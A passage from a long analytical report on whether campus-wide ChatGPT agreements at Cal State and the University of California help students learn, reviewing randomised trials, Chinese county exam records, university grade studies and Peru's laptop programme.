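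The university also argues that graduates will need AI at work. LAist's *Cal State goes all in on AI* (2026) describes the whole initiative as a bet that they will. Among student respondents, 69% also expect AI to become essential in most professions, though only 58% say so of their own careers. Students often ask for something more specific than a general-purpose chatbot. In Local News Matters' *Cal State students widely embrace AI tools but mistrust results* (2026), a mechanical engineering student wants to learn the tools engineers use. Students can also practise prompting on free accounts, so an agreement helps mainly where courses build on the paid features. The California State data don't measure whether graduates who had access through the agreement do better at work.

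### The case against

The complaint about money is fair but limited. If a full-time instructor costs $130,000 a year in pay and benefits (an assumed figure), the $13 million a year would pay for 100 instructors, or four or five per campus. They would help the students they taught a great deal, but they could not reach 470,000 people. Whether hiring them would be a better use of the money depends on whether the agreement improves learning at all.

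The agreement didn't create the problem of inconsistent course rules. Frazee describes how San Diego State students in 2023 could find AI encouraged in one section of an introductory course and forbidden in another. Farzan (2026), in *CSU went all-in on AI*, found similar variation at the University of California in September 2026, when the university had no systemwide AI product. At California State, 18% of faculty forbid AI, 6% require it, and the rest fall somewhere in between. An agreement adds a mixed message, since a student can now face a misconduct charge for using a tool her university gave her. In the survey behind *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026), 43.7% of students were unsure whether their AI use complied with university rules.

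The evidence does least to answer the objection that students may see an agreement as endorsing AI use. The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that University of California faculty warned the deal could signal endorsement of AI use in all courses. Students do seem to pay attention to such signals. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students' intended AI use at Middlebury College in Vermont differed with the policy in force. However, long after California State's agreement began, 80% of student respondents there said they would not be comfortable submitting AI-generated work as their own. But a student can honestly say this and still let a chatbot outline her essay, pick the evidence and fix the argument. If she takes the contract as permission, she can also do this in the free version, which doesn't appear in the university's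 account data.

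## What experiments show about AI use and unaided learning

The table in the last section used invented effects. Randomised experiments with students offer measured ones, but these range from a 17% fall in exam grades to a gain of about 0.3 SD. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the experiments answer different questions. A simple identity helps to sort them:

*learning = time spent × learning per minute*

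AI can change how much a student learns per minute or how long she studies. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing paragraph may learn more per minute, while one who has it write her essay mostly just saves time. If AI makes each minute of study 25% more productive and a student responds by studying 30% less, she learns 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875 times as much as before, a loss of 12.5%. If she cut her study time by only 20%, she would learn as much as before.

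Students usually learn less in the last ten minutes of revision than in the first ten, so skipping those last minutes reduces learning by less than the formula implies, because it counts every minute equally. But the formula still explains how two sound experiments can get different results. If everyone gets the same study period, the result mostly reflects learning per minute. If students can stop when they like, as they can on any campus, the result also reflects how long they study.

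### Equal time, with and without ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave students with and without AI the same time limit. In spring 2025, 211 Middlebury College undergraduates came to a computer lab, where each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later they returned for a longer unaided test and a new essay, which they had not known about in advance.

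Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the test gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), and their unaided essays were 0.24 SD better. Chance alone would produce a test gap as large as the one a week later about 7% of the time, so that result is only suggestive. Students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which may be why they remembered more.

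The estimate of the immediate gain is probably a little too high, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this difference accounts for 17% to 22% of the gain. Leaving out everyone who admitted to a violation reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how much time a student could save with AI before she learned less than she would without it. Without AI, scores rose 25.7 points, from 30.6% before the session to 56.3% after it. AI access added another 7.2 points, so learning per minute rose by about 28%. Students without AI spent an average of 33 minutes on the task. By the identity, a student with AI could have stopped seven minutes early and still matched their scores on the first test. To match their scores a week later, she could have stopped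 just over five minutes early. A student who uses ChatGPT to finish an essay in half the time saves a much larger share of her time than either figure allows.

Contractor and Reyes don't conclude from their result that wide adoption of AI will raise learning, because students in the lab had little else to do with their time. They cite a study of Chinese secondary-school pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI use lowered exam scores mainly among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got the same exam scores.

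Students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which is about right.

### A plain chatbot and a guarded one

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The pupils worked through practice problems and then sat an exam on the same material without AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

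One group practised with GPT Base, which works like the standard ChatGPT interface. Another had GPT Tutor, which runs on the same model, GPT-4, but gives hints that teachers designed and holds back the solution. The control group had no computer at all, as PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports. The table shows each AI group's average grade relative to the control group:

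| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about the same |

These are percentages of the control group's average, not points. If that average had been 60 out of 100, GPT Base would have lowered pupils' exam scores by about 10 points. Contractor and Reyes estimate the exam gap between the two AI groups at 0.18 SD. Since the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, GPT Base probably lowered scores by a little under 0.2 SD.

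A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were working very well. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base to get through the problems without learning how to solve them. GPT Tutor's guardrails removed nearly all of the harm, but the pupils who used it learned no more than pupils without AI. The result is evidence that GPT Tutor is safer than GPT Base, but it gives a school no reason to buy either.

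Ordinary ChatGPT helped students at Middlebury but hurt pupils in Turkey. The two groups differed in age and subject, but the type of task may matter more. When the assignment is a set of maths problems, pupils learn by solving them, so a pupil who takes the answers from a chatbot misses that learning. The Middlebury students had to understand a topic, and even those who let ChatGPT help with the essay could use the time they saved to read. Universities set both kinds of work, and their weekly problem sets are much more like the Turkish sessions.

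### Tutoring use and delegating use

Some experiments find no overall effect. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 students study a new topic with a browser only, with AI, or with AI and guidance on using it. Access to AI made no difference, on average, to their results on an exam taken without it. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, also found no overall effect in two laboratory experiments.

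These null results conflict less with the Middlebury result than they seem to. If the three groups in Franco and colleagues' study were equal in size, each had about 190 students. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 SD, so the study could easily have missed a true gain or loss of 0.1 SD.

An average effect of zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. Students with AI access attempted fewer practice questions, so the chatbot replaced some of their ordinary study. Those who pasted the practice questions into the chatbot got through more of them than other AI users but did worse on the exam. Women with high grades pasted in questions least, performed best, and seem to have gained most from the guided version. Lehmann and colleagues also found signs that the effect depends on whether students use AI in place of their own learning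 activities.

At Middlebury, a research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by how they had used ChatGPT. Of these students, 61% used it only as a tutor, 27% mixed tutoring with delegating, and 9% only delegated. Those who only delegated scored 1.50 SD above the control group on their first essay, but 0.14 SD below it a week later, when they wrote without AI. Students who used ChatGPT only as a tutor scored 0.34 SD above the control group on the first essay and 0.24 SD above it on the second.

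The pattern is striking, but the data are very thin. Only about 70 students used the AI account, and only six or seven of them were pure delegators. These students also chose to delegate, so they may have cared less about the topic to begin with. The same objection applies to the students who copy-pasted.

Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes list six in which learners used the same AI tool under different instructions or restrictions. Steering students towards using the tool as a tutor raised later scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD, including the 0.18 SD gap between the two Turkish chatbots. It made no clear difference in the other two, one of which tested the guidance that Franco and colleagues gave.

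The Chilean trial by Gallegos is the most useful of the six for a university because it took place in a real course with real exams. Before the final, Gallegos emailed a random half of about 290 econometrics students advice on using the course's AI assistant as a tutor, such as working step by step and checking answers, along with prompts for generating practice questions. The other half had the same assistant but got no emails. Students who got the advice scored 0.21 SD higher and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass the exam. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple choice.

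A gain of 0.21 SD is large for three emails, perhaps too large. The share of students who reported tutor-style use rose by only 10 percentage points. If those students accounted for the entire gain, each would have improved by about 2 SD, which is not believable. The emails may have helped students in ways the survey missed, such as prompting them to do more practice questions, or the true effect may be smaller than 0.21 SD.

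Guiding students' use of AI is also different from restricting it. In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD over studying from a textbook alone, but making students read first reduced the benefit.

Contractor and Reyes offer a simple model of why some students delegate work to AI. Before AI, even a student who cared only about her grade had to read, search and write to earn it, and she learned along the way. Once a chatbot can write the essay, her own work no longer improves the grade, so she does less of it. In the model, she delegates when the AI's essay is good enough compared with her own, and a student who values knowledge for its own sake requires a better AI essay before she delegates. Better AI therefore helps learning by explaining things more clearly, but hinders it by leading more students to delegate. The Middlebury students used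 GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

The model also implies that the 9% figure is a poor guide to ordinary coursework. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers on unaided tests, and they had no other deadlines competing for those 35 minutes. In contrast, many courses give marks for homework that a chatbot can do in seconds.

### An experiment that students stopped

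In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) randomly assigned about 95 students in an operations research course at Corvinus University of Budapest to spend a term either using AI in classes and exams or working without it. To keep grades fair, they topped up the marks of whichever group did worse. Students complained to the university, then to the press and the Hungarian government. A week before the exam period, the university merged the groups and let everyone use AI.

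One student complained that no number of bonus points could make up for hours of extra study while the other group finished in a few minutes. The student evidently expected AI to save a lot of time.

All students took a paper test of 50 true-or-false statements without AI. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. The AI group averaged 30.1 and the offline group 27.7. If students knew some answers and guessed the rest, the AI group knew only about 10 of the 50. Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled AI use lowers knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. Their data can't support that conclusion, because earlier students did not take the same test, this one counted for only 10 of 100 points, and the offline group did slightly worse than the AI group. The scores are poor, but a dull test worth few points might have produced similar scores before ChatGPT.

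### Instructor-designed AI at 19 universities

In the largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) assumed that students have access to chatbots. They worked with 42 instructors and 7,200 students over three semesters from spring 2025. Each instructor proposed a way to use AI in their own course, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce it at once or a term later.

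The instructors came up with 33 types of activity. Many built AI coaches that ask questions instead of giving the answer, or tutors that generate practice exams. Some had students defend a business recommendation to a simulated executive. In one "error hunt", students compared an AI agent's work with their own reasoning, which is close to direct practice in overseeing AI.

Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised, in-person exams, most of them on paper. They used difference-in-differences, with the waiting classes as the comparison group. The designed AI raised scores by 0.32 SD in the student-level analysis (95% CI 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD in the class-level analysis (95% CI 0.02 to 0.51), so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about half an SD. They found no clear change in student engagement or satisfaction.

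The trial's implications for a campus-wide agreement depend on which AI tools the waiting students could already use. The rules for proposals required a design to go beyond students' "ambient AI usage", and simply allowing ChatGPT on homework did not qualify. This makes it fairly clear that the waiting students generally had ordinary chatbots, so the trial compares designed AI with unmanaged AI.

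It therefore can't show whether students learn more than they would with no AI. If ordinary chatbots had lowered exam scores by 0.3 SD in every class, a gain of 0.3 SD from the instructors' designs would only return scores to what they would have been without AI.

Li and colleagues say that their result contradicts the negative findings of other major studies, including Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey. But that experiment compared students who used a plain chatbot with students who used no AI, so both results can be right. The slight fall in grades in the University of Maryland trial is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' result, although Maryland built its assistant centrally and few students used it.

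The trial has limits, several of which Li and colleagues state themselves:

- Nearly all the courses were in applied science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), with topics such as statistics and optimisation.
- Few classes used the AI for a second or third term, so it is unclear whether the gain persists when a course runs again.
- The sample is too small to show which designs worked.
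- The researchers left out ten class-terms whose exams could not rule out AI use, a decision they had not registered in advance. It was the right one for measuring unaided skill, but choices made after a study begins always deserve some suspicion.

The instructors were also volunteers willing to build something new, and each chose the exam used as the measure, though before knowing when their class would start. When students named what they liked, 49% mentioned extra practice and exam preparation, and only 2% mentioned critical thinking. Part of the gain may reflect better preparation for a particular exam, which is still real learning but may not carry over to other kinds of problems.

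Good designs also work only if students use them. About half of the instructors Li and colleagues interviewed described uneven use, and one said students ignored the AI unless it earned them bonus points or counted towards a requirement. The problem is worse with young children. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary pupils who were supposed to use an AI tutoring platform on their own never did, even though they had set times for it.

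### When students keep AI during the test

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI's economic research team. More than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. The researchers randomly assigned each class period to receive access to ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training taught students to explain why a solution might work and when it might fail, and did not involve AI.

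Students with ChatGPT scored almost one point higher on a five-point scale. The training didn't raise these scores, but it led students to produce a wider range of ideas and explain them better. Students who had ChatGPT and the training showed both benefits.

OpenAI, the vendor, helped run this study and published the summary, which is a reason for some caution. A more serious problem is that students had access to ChatGPT while doing the scored work, so the scores don't show what they could do without it. OpenAI itself says that an answer reveals less about a student's understanding when AI can polish it. The training result is more relevant to independent reasoning because it suggests that practice in causal reasoning can improve students' explanations with or without a chatbot.

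Research reviews can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that the effect of AI did not differ significantly by discipline, length of the intervention, chatbot platform or model version. Taken at face value, this would mean a university can expect similar results from an hour of AI use and from a term of it.

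Li and colleagues object that some of the pooled studies test students while they can still use AI, and cite a 2025 critique by Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and Kirschner, *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause*. Such a study can show a large "learning" gain even if the students learned nothing. If a pool contains enough of these studies, its average is hard to interpret, and comparing short studies with long ones doesn't solve this problem.

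Contractor and Reyes avoid the problem by pooling only randomised experiments that tested students without AI. Across 14 studies besides their own, the average gain is 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is good evidence that AI can help people learn, but much weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary chatbots, because many of the 14 studies tested tutors with restrictions or other special features.

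### How the results fit together

The main trials differ in the AI they tested and, just as importantly, in what the comparison group had:

| Trial | AI tested | Comparison group | Length | Effect on unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | ordinary ChatGPT | web and library, no AI | 35 minutes | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD after a week |
| Bastani and colleagues | plain chatbot | no AI | practice on 15% of the curriculum | −17% |
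| Bastani and colleagues | chatbot with guardrails | no AI | practice on 15% of the curriculum | about zero |
| Franco and colleagues | AI with or without guidance | browsing, no AI | one laboratory study phase | no average effect |
| Gallegos | advice on tutoring use | same assistant, no advice | run-up to a final exam | +0.21 SD |
| Li and colleagues | instructor-designed AI | mostly ordinary chatbots | one term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

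Experiments that compare students using AI with students who have none have found both gains and losses in unaided learning. The outcome seems to depend on how many students delegate their work to it and whether they keep studying for as long as before. When students already had chatbots, adding guidance or a course-specific design raised scores in both trials in the table, but not at Maryland.

Trials of purpose-built AI tutors need careful reading because they often compare the tutor with something better than ordinary study. In *StudentBench* (2026), which had 2,383 participants, an hour of AI tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, produced gains equivalent to those from an hour with a human tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, 165 British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with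 a human one, but a human tutor checked every AI message before it went out. A campus-wide agreement does not replace human tutors, and nobody checks the AI's messages. The gains from Khanmigo in Tennessee resemble those from ordinary practice on the Khan Academy platform, so the chatbot may have added little.

An experiment that matched a campus-wide agreement would give some students a general-purpose chatbot, leave them to decide when and how to use it, and let the others keep their free accounts. It would run for at least a term and end with an unaided exam. None of these trials meets all these conditions. The Middlebury trial used the right kind of tool and let students choose how to use it, but the comparison group had no AI and nobody could save much time. The Turkish trial used a similar tool but studied younger pupils in supervised sessions. The trial by Li and colleagues had the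 right comparison group, length and exams, but its instructors did a great deal of work that no contract requires.

Before the midterm, Gallegos encouraged a random third of the students to use an AI assistant. This may be the closest match to a campus-wide agreement, since every student already had access to the assistant. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, and midterm scores did not change detectably. But even if each new user had gained or lost 0.2 SD, the group's average would have moved by only about 0.02 SD, far too little for a trial with 303 students to detect.

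## What exam and grade records show over months and years

The trials of ordinary chatbots all ended within a term, so they can't show what happens to students who use AI for years. Exam and grade records cover longer periods and many more students, and they reflect AI use that students chose. But because students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, researchers have to rule out other explanations for any change they find.

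### Exam scores in a Chinese county

The most worrying records come from a county in central China with more than a million people. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 30 months of records, ending in June 2025, for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. That month, the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. Reported use had risen from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% of students, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

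Students started using AI in different months, so the researchers repeated the difference-in-differences calculation for each starting month. For students who started in March 2024, for example, they compared the change in scores since February with the change among students who never started. They then averaged the results by how long students had been using AI.

| Outcome | Change among AI users | Time since first use |
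|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | from 64 to 45 minutes | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% (1.4 SD) | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% (1.5 SD) | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% (1.3 SD) | 2 years or more |

The percentages are relative to the average score of students who had not started using AI. Monthly exams test recent material, and the loss on them took about six months to reach full size. The entrance exams cover several years of work, so a student who first used AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. That probably explains why the full loss on the entrance exams took about two years to appear.

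The trials in the last section mostly tested mathematics or a single new topic, but the Chinese records cover several subjects. Losses averaged 27% in social science subjects such as politics and geography, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Students who were in the top third before they used AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for those in the bottom third, which should worry selective universities.

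### Why less homework time cannot be the whole explanation

Homework time fell by 30%. Learning equals time spent multiplied by learning per minute, so a student who learns 10% more per minute with AI would learn 23% less from homework than before (0.70 × 1.10 = 0.77). She would have to learn 43% more per minute to break even, well above the gain of about 28% in the Middlebury experiment.

But homework takes up only 7 to 9 of these students' 42 to 44 hours of study a week, so total study time fell by 5% to 6%. Suppose exam scores are proportional to learning and every hour of study teaches the same amount. Then homework accounts for at most about a fifth of what students learn, and it would have to teach them almost nothing for exam scores to fall by 20%. If homework accounts for half of their learning, the amount they learn from it must have fallen by 40%, which is more than the fall in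 homework time, so they must also have learned less per minute.

Strömberg and colleagues offer several reasons why the loss could be so large. Solving problems teaches more than spending the same time on other kinds of study. Students who skip that practice may also understand less in class, and those who hand their weekend homework to a chatbot probably do the same with smaller weekday tasks.

The homework records support this explanation. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. Their homework scores were about what a chatbot would get on similar questions, but their exam scores were very low. If no other students lost anything, these students lost about 25% on average.

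AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. This suggests that AI made their study time neither more nor less productive. They may still have lost a little, because non-users averaged 64 minutes and those who spent longer on homework tended to do better in exams. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the study, cites Strömberg as saying that only four students spent more than 65 minutes on homework once they had used AI for more than five months.

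Strömberg and colleagues do not treat the link between homework time and exam scores as causal, because students who kept working for 50 minutes or more may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot. Requiring students to spend longer on homework therefore might not help.

### Whether the loss can really be this large

A loss of 1.4 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls the effect "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. He compares it with the 0.31 SD gain found in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

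The choice of unit accounts for some of this. The 1.4 SD loss is measured on each student's average over seven to nine subjects, which varies less than scores in one subject. Measured against the spread of scores within single subjects, the loss is about half as large. In mathematics it was 0.84 SD, enough to move the middle student to about the 20th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues also point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish experiment, but this offers limited reassurance because the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 SD.

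The small spread of the averages is a little odd, because students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics too. If scores in eight subjects had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, averaging them would reduce the spread by only about a fifth. Here the spread halved, which would require a correlation of about 0.14. There may be an innocent explanation, but the small spread is a good reason to check whether the result holds elsewhere.

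Another weakness is that students had to remember when they first used AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Exam scores did not start to fall before the reported dates, as they would have if students had reported dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the loss appear to build up more slowly than it did, without changing its final size.

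Students also decided for themselves whether to use AI. Before the users started, their exam scores were within about 0.2% of the scores of students who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. But a later event could have both lowered a student's scores and led her to use AI. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving to work elsewhere. The researchers respond that such large falls almost never happen without AI. They found only five non-users whose average score fell by more than 20% over six months, even though most students were still non-users in 2022 and 2023. Family troubles may explain a small part of the loss, but surely not most of it.

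Several other checks point the same way:

- Teachers might have written easier exams for classes with many AI users. On county-wide exams, where every school used the same questions, the loss was 23%.
- AI users might have distracted their classmates, but non-users' scores did not vary with the share of AI users in their class.
- Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

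The evidence for the entrance-exam estimates is weaker. Students sit these exams only once or twice, so the researchers could not compare trends in earlier scores. The average loss across all AI users was 7%. The figures of 18% and 24% come from students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, when few students did.

After these checks, it seems very likely that AI use did some harm in this county. How much is less certain, and records from a second county would help more than further tests on this one.

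The loss per user also shrank. Five months after starting, AI users scored about 25% lower in early 2023 and 16% lower by June 2025. The pattern was much the same among students who had all started in October 2022, so it does not simply reflect a different kind of student taking up AI later. Students or teachers may have adapted. But the loss across the whole county grew because many more students were using AI. The county's average exam score was 3.4% lower because of AI over the first two school years, and 9.9% lower by June 2025.

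A teacher who sees only one subject may easily miss such a loss, because about 4% of non-users' monthly records in a single subject show a fall as large as the one Strömberg and colleagues attribute to AI. University lecturers also see only one subject, and most of them teach a student for only one term.

It isn't clear how well these results apply to universities. The Chinese students spend 35 hours a week in class, while university students do much more of their learning alone, where they can easily delegate it to AI. But the older students in the county lost less than the younger ones (17% against 24%), though teachers said this was partly because high schools supervised them more closely.

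The study also compares using AI with not using it, so it can't show what an agreement adds where most students already use chatbots.

### Grades at three universities

Studies of university records have had to rely mostly on final grades, which usually combine coursework with supervised exams. Three studies compare how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in courses where AI can do much of the graded work and in courses where it can do less. They measure the effect of AI becoming available to everyone, not the effect of a campus-wide agreement.

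Grades rose most clearly at a large public university in Texas. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades in 319 courses from 2018 to 2025. He used syllabuses the university published before ChatGPT came out to measure what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding. Going from no such tasks to only such tasks raised the share of A grades by 13 percentage points. In the average course, 24% of tasks involved writing or coding, which implies a rise of about 3 points.

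Chirikov then compared courses by how much homework counted toward the grade. In courses where it counted for less than the median, the estimated rise in A grades was under 2 points and could easily be due to chance. The rise was 16 points larger in courses where homework counted for more. If the rise came from students learning more, grades should have gone up in exam-based courses too. This is good evidence that some of the new A grades were given for work done by AI.

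Chirikov's estimates suggest a less dramatic change than he described to the news site Axios in *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026), where he said, "We have a C student who is now an A student". The clearest falls were in the shares of A-minus, B-plus and B-minus grades. The share of C grades fell by about one point, which could be chance.

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) compared courses at an Israeli university where take-home work or presentations made up at least 40% of the grade with courses where they made up 10% or less. Grades in the first group rose relative to the second by 1.0 point out of 100 in the first year after ChatGPT's release and by 1.5 in the second year. When the researchers matched similar courses, the second-year gain fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 points,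 too little to distinguish from zero.

Records from a large university in the American Midwest show much less change. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the records of 138,386 students and used 2019 course syllabuses to work out how much of each grade came from unsupervised work. They found that the availability of generative AI had no robust effect on average grades, and they found no detectable difference between students with stronger and weaker academic records.

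Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also put the three sets of results on a four-point grade scale, where the step from B to B-plus is 0.3 points:

| Study | Comparison | Estimated rise in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Chirikov | only writing and coding tasks against none | 0.12 |
| Hausman and colleagues | mostly take-home courses against mostly exam courses | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | only unsupervised work against none | 0.01 to 0.07 |

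The studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do. Even the largest estimate is under half a step, and most of the differences in average grades are small enough to be due to chance.

### How the pandemic blurs the comparison

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues give two estimates of AI's effect on grades because they could not tell how long the pandemic's effects on grading lasted. From 2020 to 2022, grades in courses with only unsupervised work fell by 0.060 points relative to courses with no unsupervised work. After ChatGPT's release, these relative grades were 0.010 points higher than before the pandemic. If the pandemic's effect had worn off by 2023, AI raised grades by only that 0.010 points. If it would otherwise have continued, AI also offset the 0.060-point fall, so it raised grades by about 0.07 points. Only the second estimate is clearly different from zero, and the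 true effect could be anywhere between the two.

The Israeli comparison has a similar problem. Its baseline year is 2021–22, when universities were still returning to normal teaching, and take-home and exam courses may have changed at different speeds. Courses could also switch groups between years. When Hausman and colleagues held constant how much of each course AI could do, the second-year effect was close to zero.

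Chirikov used only autumn terms, because the pandemic badly disrupted just one of them, and his results held when he left out autumn 2020. But he measured courses using their 2022 syllabuses, which may still have reflected pandemic teaching. At the Midwestern university, switching from 2019 to 2022 syllabuses raised the lower estimate from 0.010 to 0.078 points. Chirikov's main estimate may be less sensitive to the choice of syllabus year, because he counted tasks rather than their weight in the grade. The homework weights in his second test also come from 2022.

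### Why grades say little about learning

Suppose a course weights homework and a supervised exam equally, and the average student scores 80 on homework and 70 on the exam, for a final grade of 75. If her scores change by the percentages in the Chinese study, her homework score rises to 94.4 and her exam score falls to 56. Her final grade is then 75.2, almost the same as before, even though she has learned a good deal less.

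Many instructors also grade on a curve, which can keep the average stable however much students know. Others may have made take-home work harder or graded it more strictly. At the Midwestern university, instructors did not generally switch to exams after ChatGPT's release, and unsupervised work still made up between 50% and 63% of the grade for the median student. These figures come from syllabi, which do not show how hard the assignments were.

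Comparing courses also misses any loss they share. A student who stops reading for her essay course, for example, may stop doing practice problems for her exam course too. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect shared effects.

They did test whether grades still reflected students' earlier performance. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, a university admissions test, earned on average 0.21 more grade points than others in the same course. This link weakened over time, but no more in courses with unsupervised work than elsewhere. So AI does not seem to have disrupted the ranking of students in those courses. But the ranking could have stayed the same even if every student had learned less.

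### Are students less prepared for later courses?

A better test of lasting harm is how students do in later courses that they can't pass with AI. Hausman and colleagues compared students who took first-year courses before and after ChatGPT's release. In second-year courses where AI could do much of the work, those with AI experience scored 0.9 points higher out of 100. In courses where it could not, they scored 0.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.2. The lower score fits the researchers' suggestion that early AI use may leave students less prepared to work unaided, but it is also consistent with no loss.

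The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) states more confidently that many students in majors with a fixed sequence of courses reach upper-division classes less prepared, partly because they relied on AI earlier. As evidence, it cites one article about failing grades in spring 2026 from the Daily Californian, Berkeley's student newspaper.

Slashdot, quoting that article, reports that 35.3% of students in the introductory course CS 10 and 10.6% in CS 61A received an F. In the two previous springs, neither course's F rate exceeded 10%. Hoodline's *Berkeley CS Fail Surge Blamed On Bots And Broken Math* (2026) reports an F rate of 16.8% in EECS 127. Only EECS 127 is an upper-division course, so the rates in the other two are very weak evidence of whether earlier university courses prepared students for later ones.

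Dan Garcia, who taught both introductory courses, thinks the main cause was a "vast increase in academic dishonesty" involving chatbots. He also found his once-full office hours empty. However, the failure rates alone do not separate students who failed an exam from students who lost marks for cheating.

Instructors also named weak mathematics and understaffing as possible causes. The College Fix's *Number of students failing UC Berkeley computer science engineering classes soars* quotes a letter in which professors defend requiring SAT or ACT mathematics scores for admission, because gaps in preparation otherwise show up in the classroom. Such gaps would have begun in high school. Hoodline reports that some classes also tightened their grading or dropped large projects. If those changes applied to the spring grades, more students could have failed even if they knew as much as earlier students.

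The timing is also puzzling, because students already had capable chatbots in spring 2024 and 2025, when far fewer of them failed. Better coding tools, a harder exam or a stricter grading scheme may explain the increase in 2026. The University of California's systemwide ChatGPT agreement could not have contributed, because it began in December 2026. To separate the causes, Berkeley would need to compare how students with similar mathematics scores at entry performed on the same supervised exam questions in different years.

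## What earlier school and university technology programmes did to learning

ChatGPT Edu went on sale in 2024, so no student has yet spent four years at a university that provided it. But schools and universities have bought other technology for everyone, and researchers followed one such purchase for ten years. These older programmes show what can affect whether a large purchase changes test scores.

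### Laptops for rural schools in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project that began at MIT, aimed to give children in poor regions a cheap, sturdy laptop designed for learning. Peru bought about 900,000 of them, more than any other country. Each cost about $200, when the country was spending roughly $438 a year on each primary pupil. The laptops came with 39 applications and around 200 e-books, but hardly any of the rural schools in the programme's first trial had internet access.

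For that trial, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012, *Technology and Child Development*) randomly assigned 319 primary schools to receive laptops or go without. After about 15 months, the schools with laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the others. Yet the estimated effect on maths and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.11 standard deviations.

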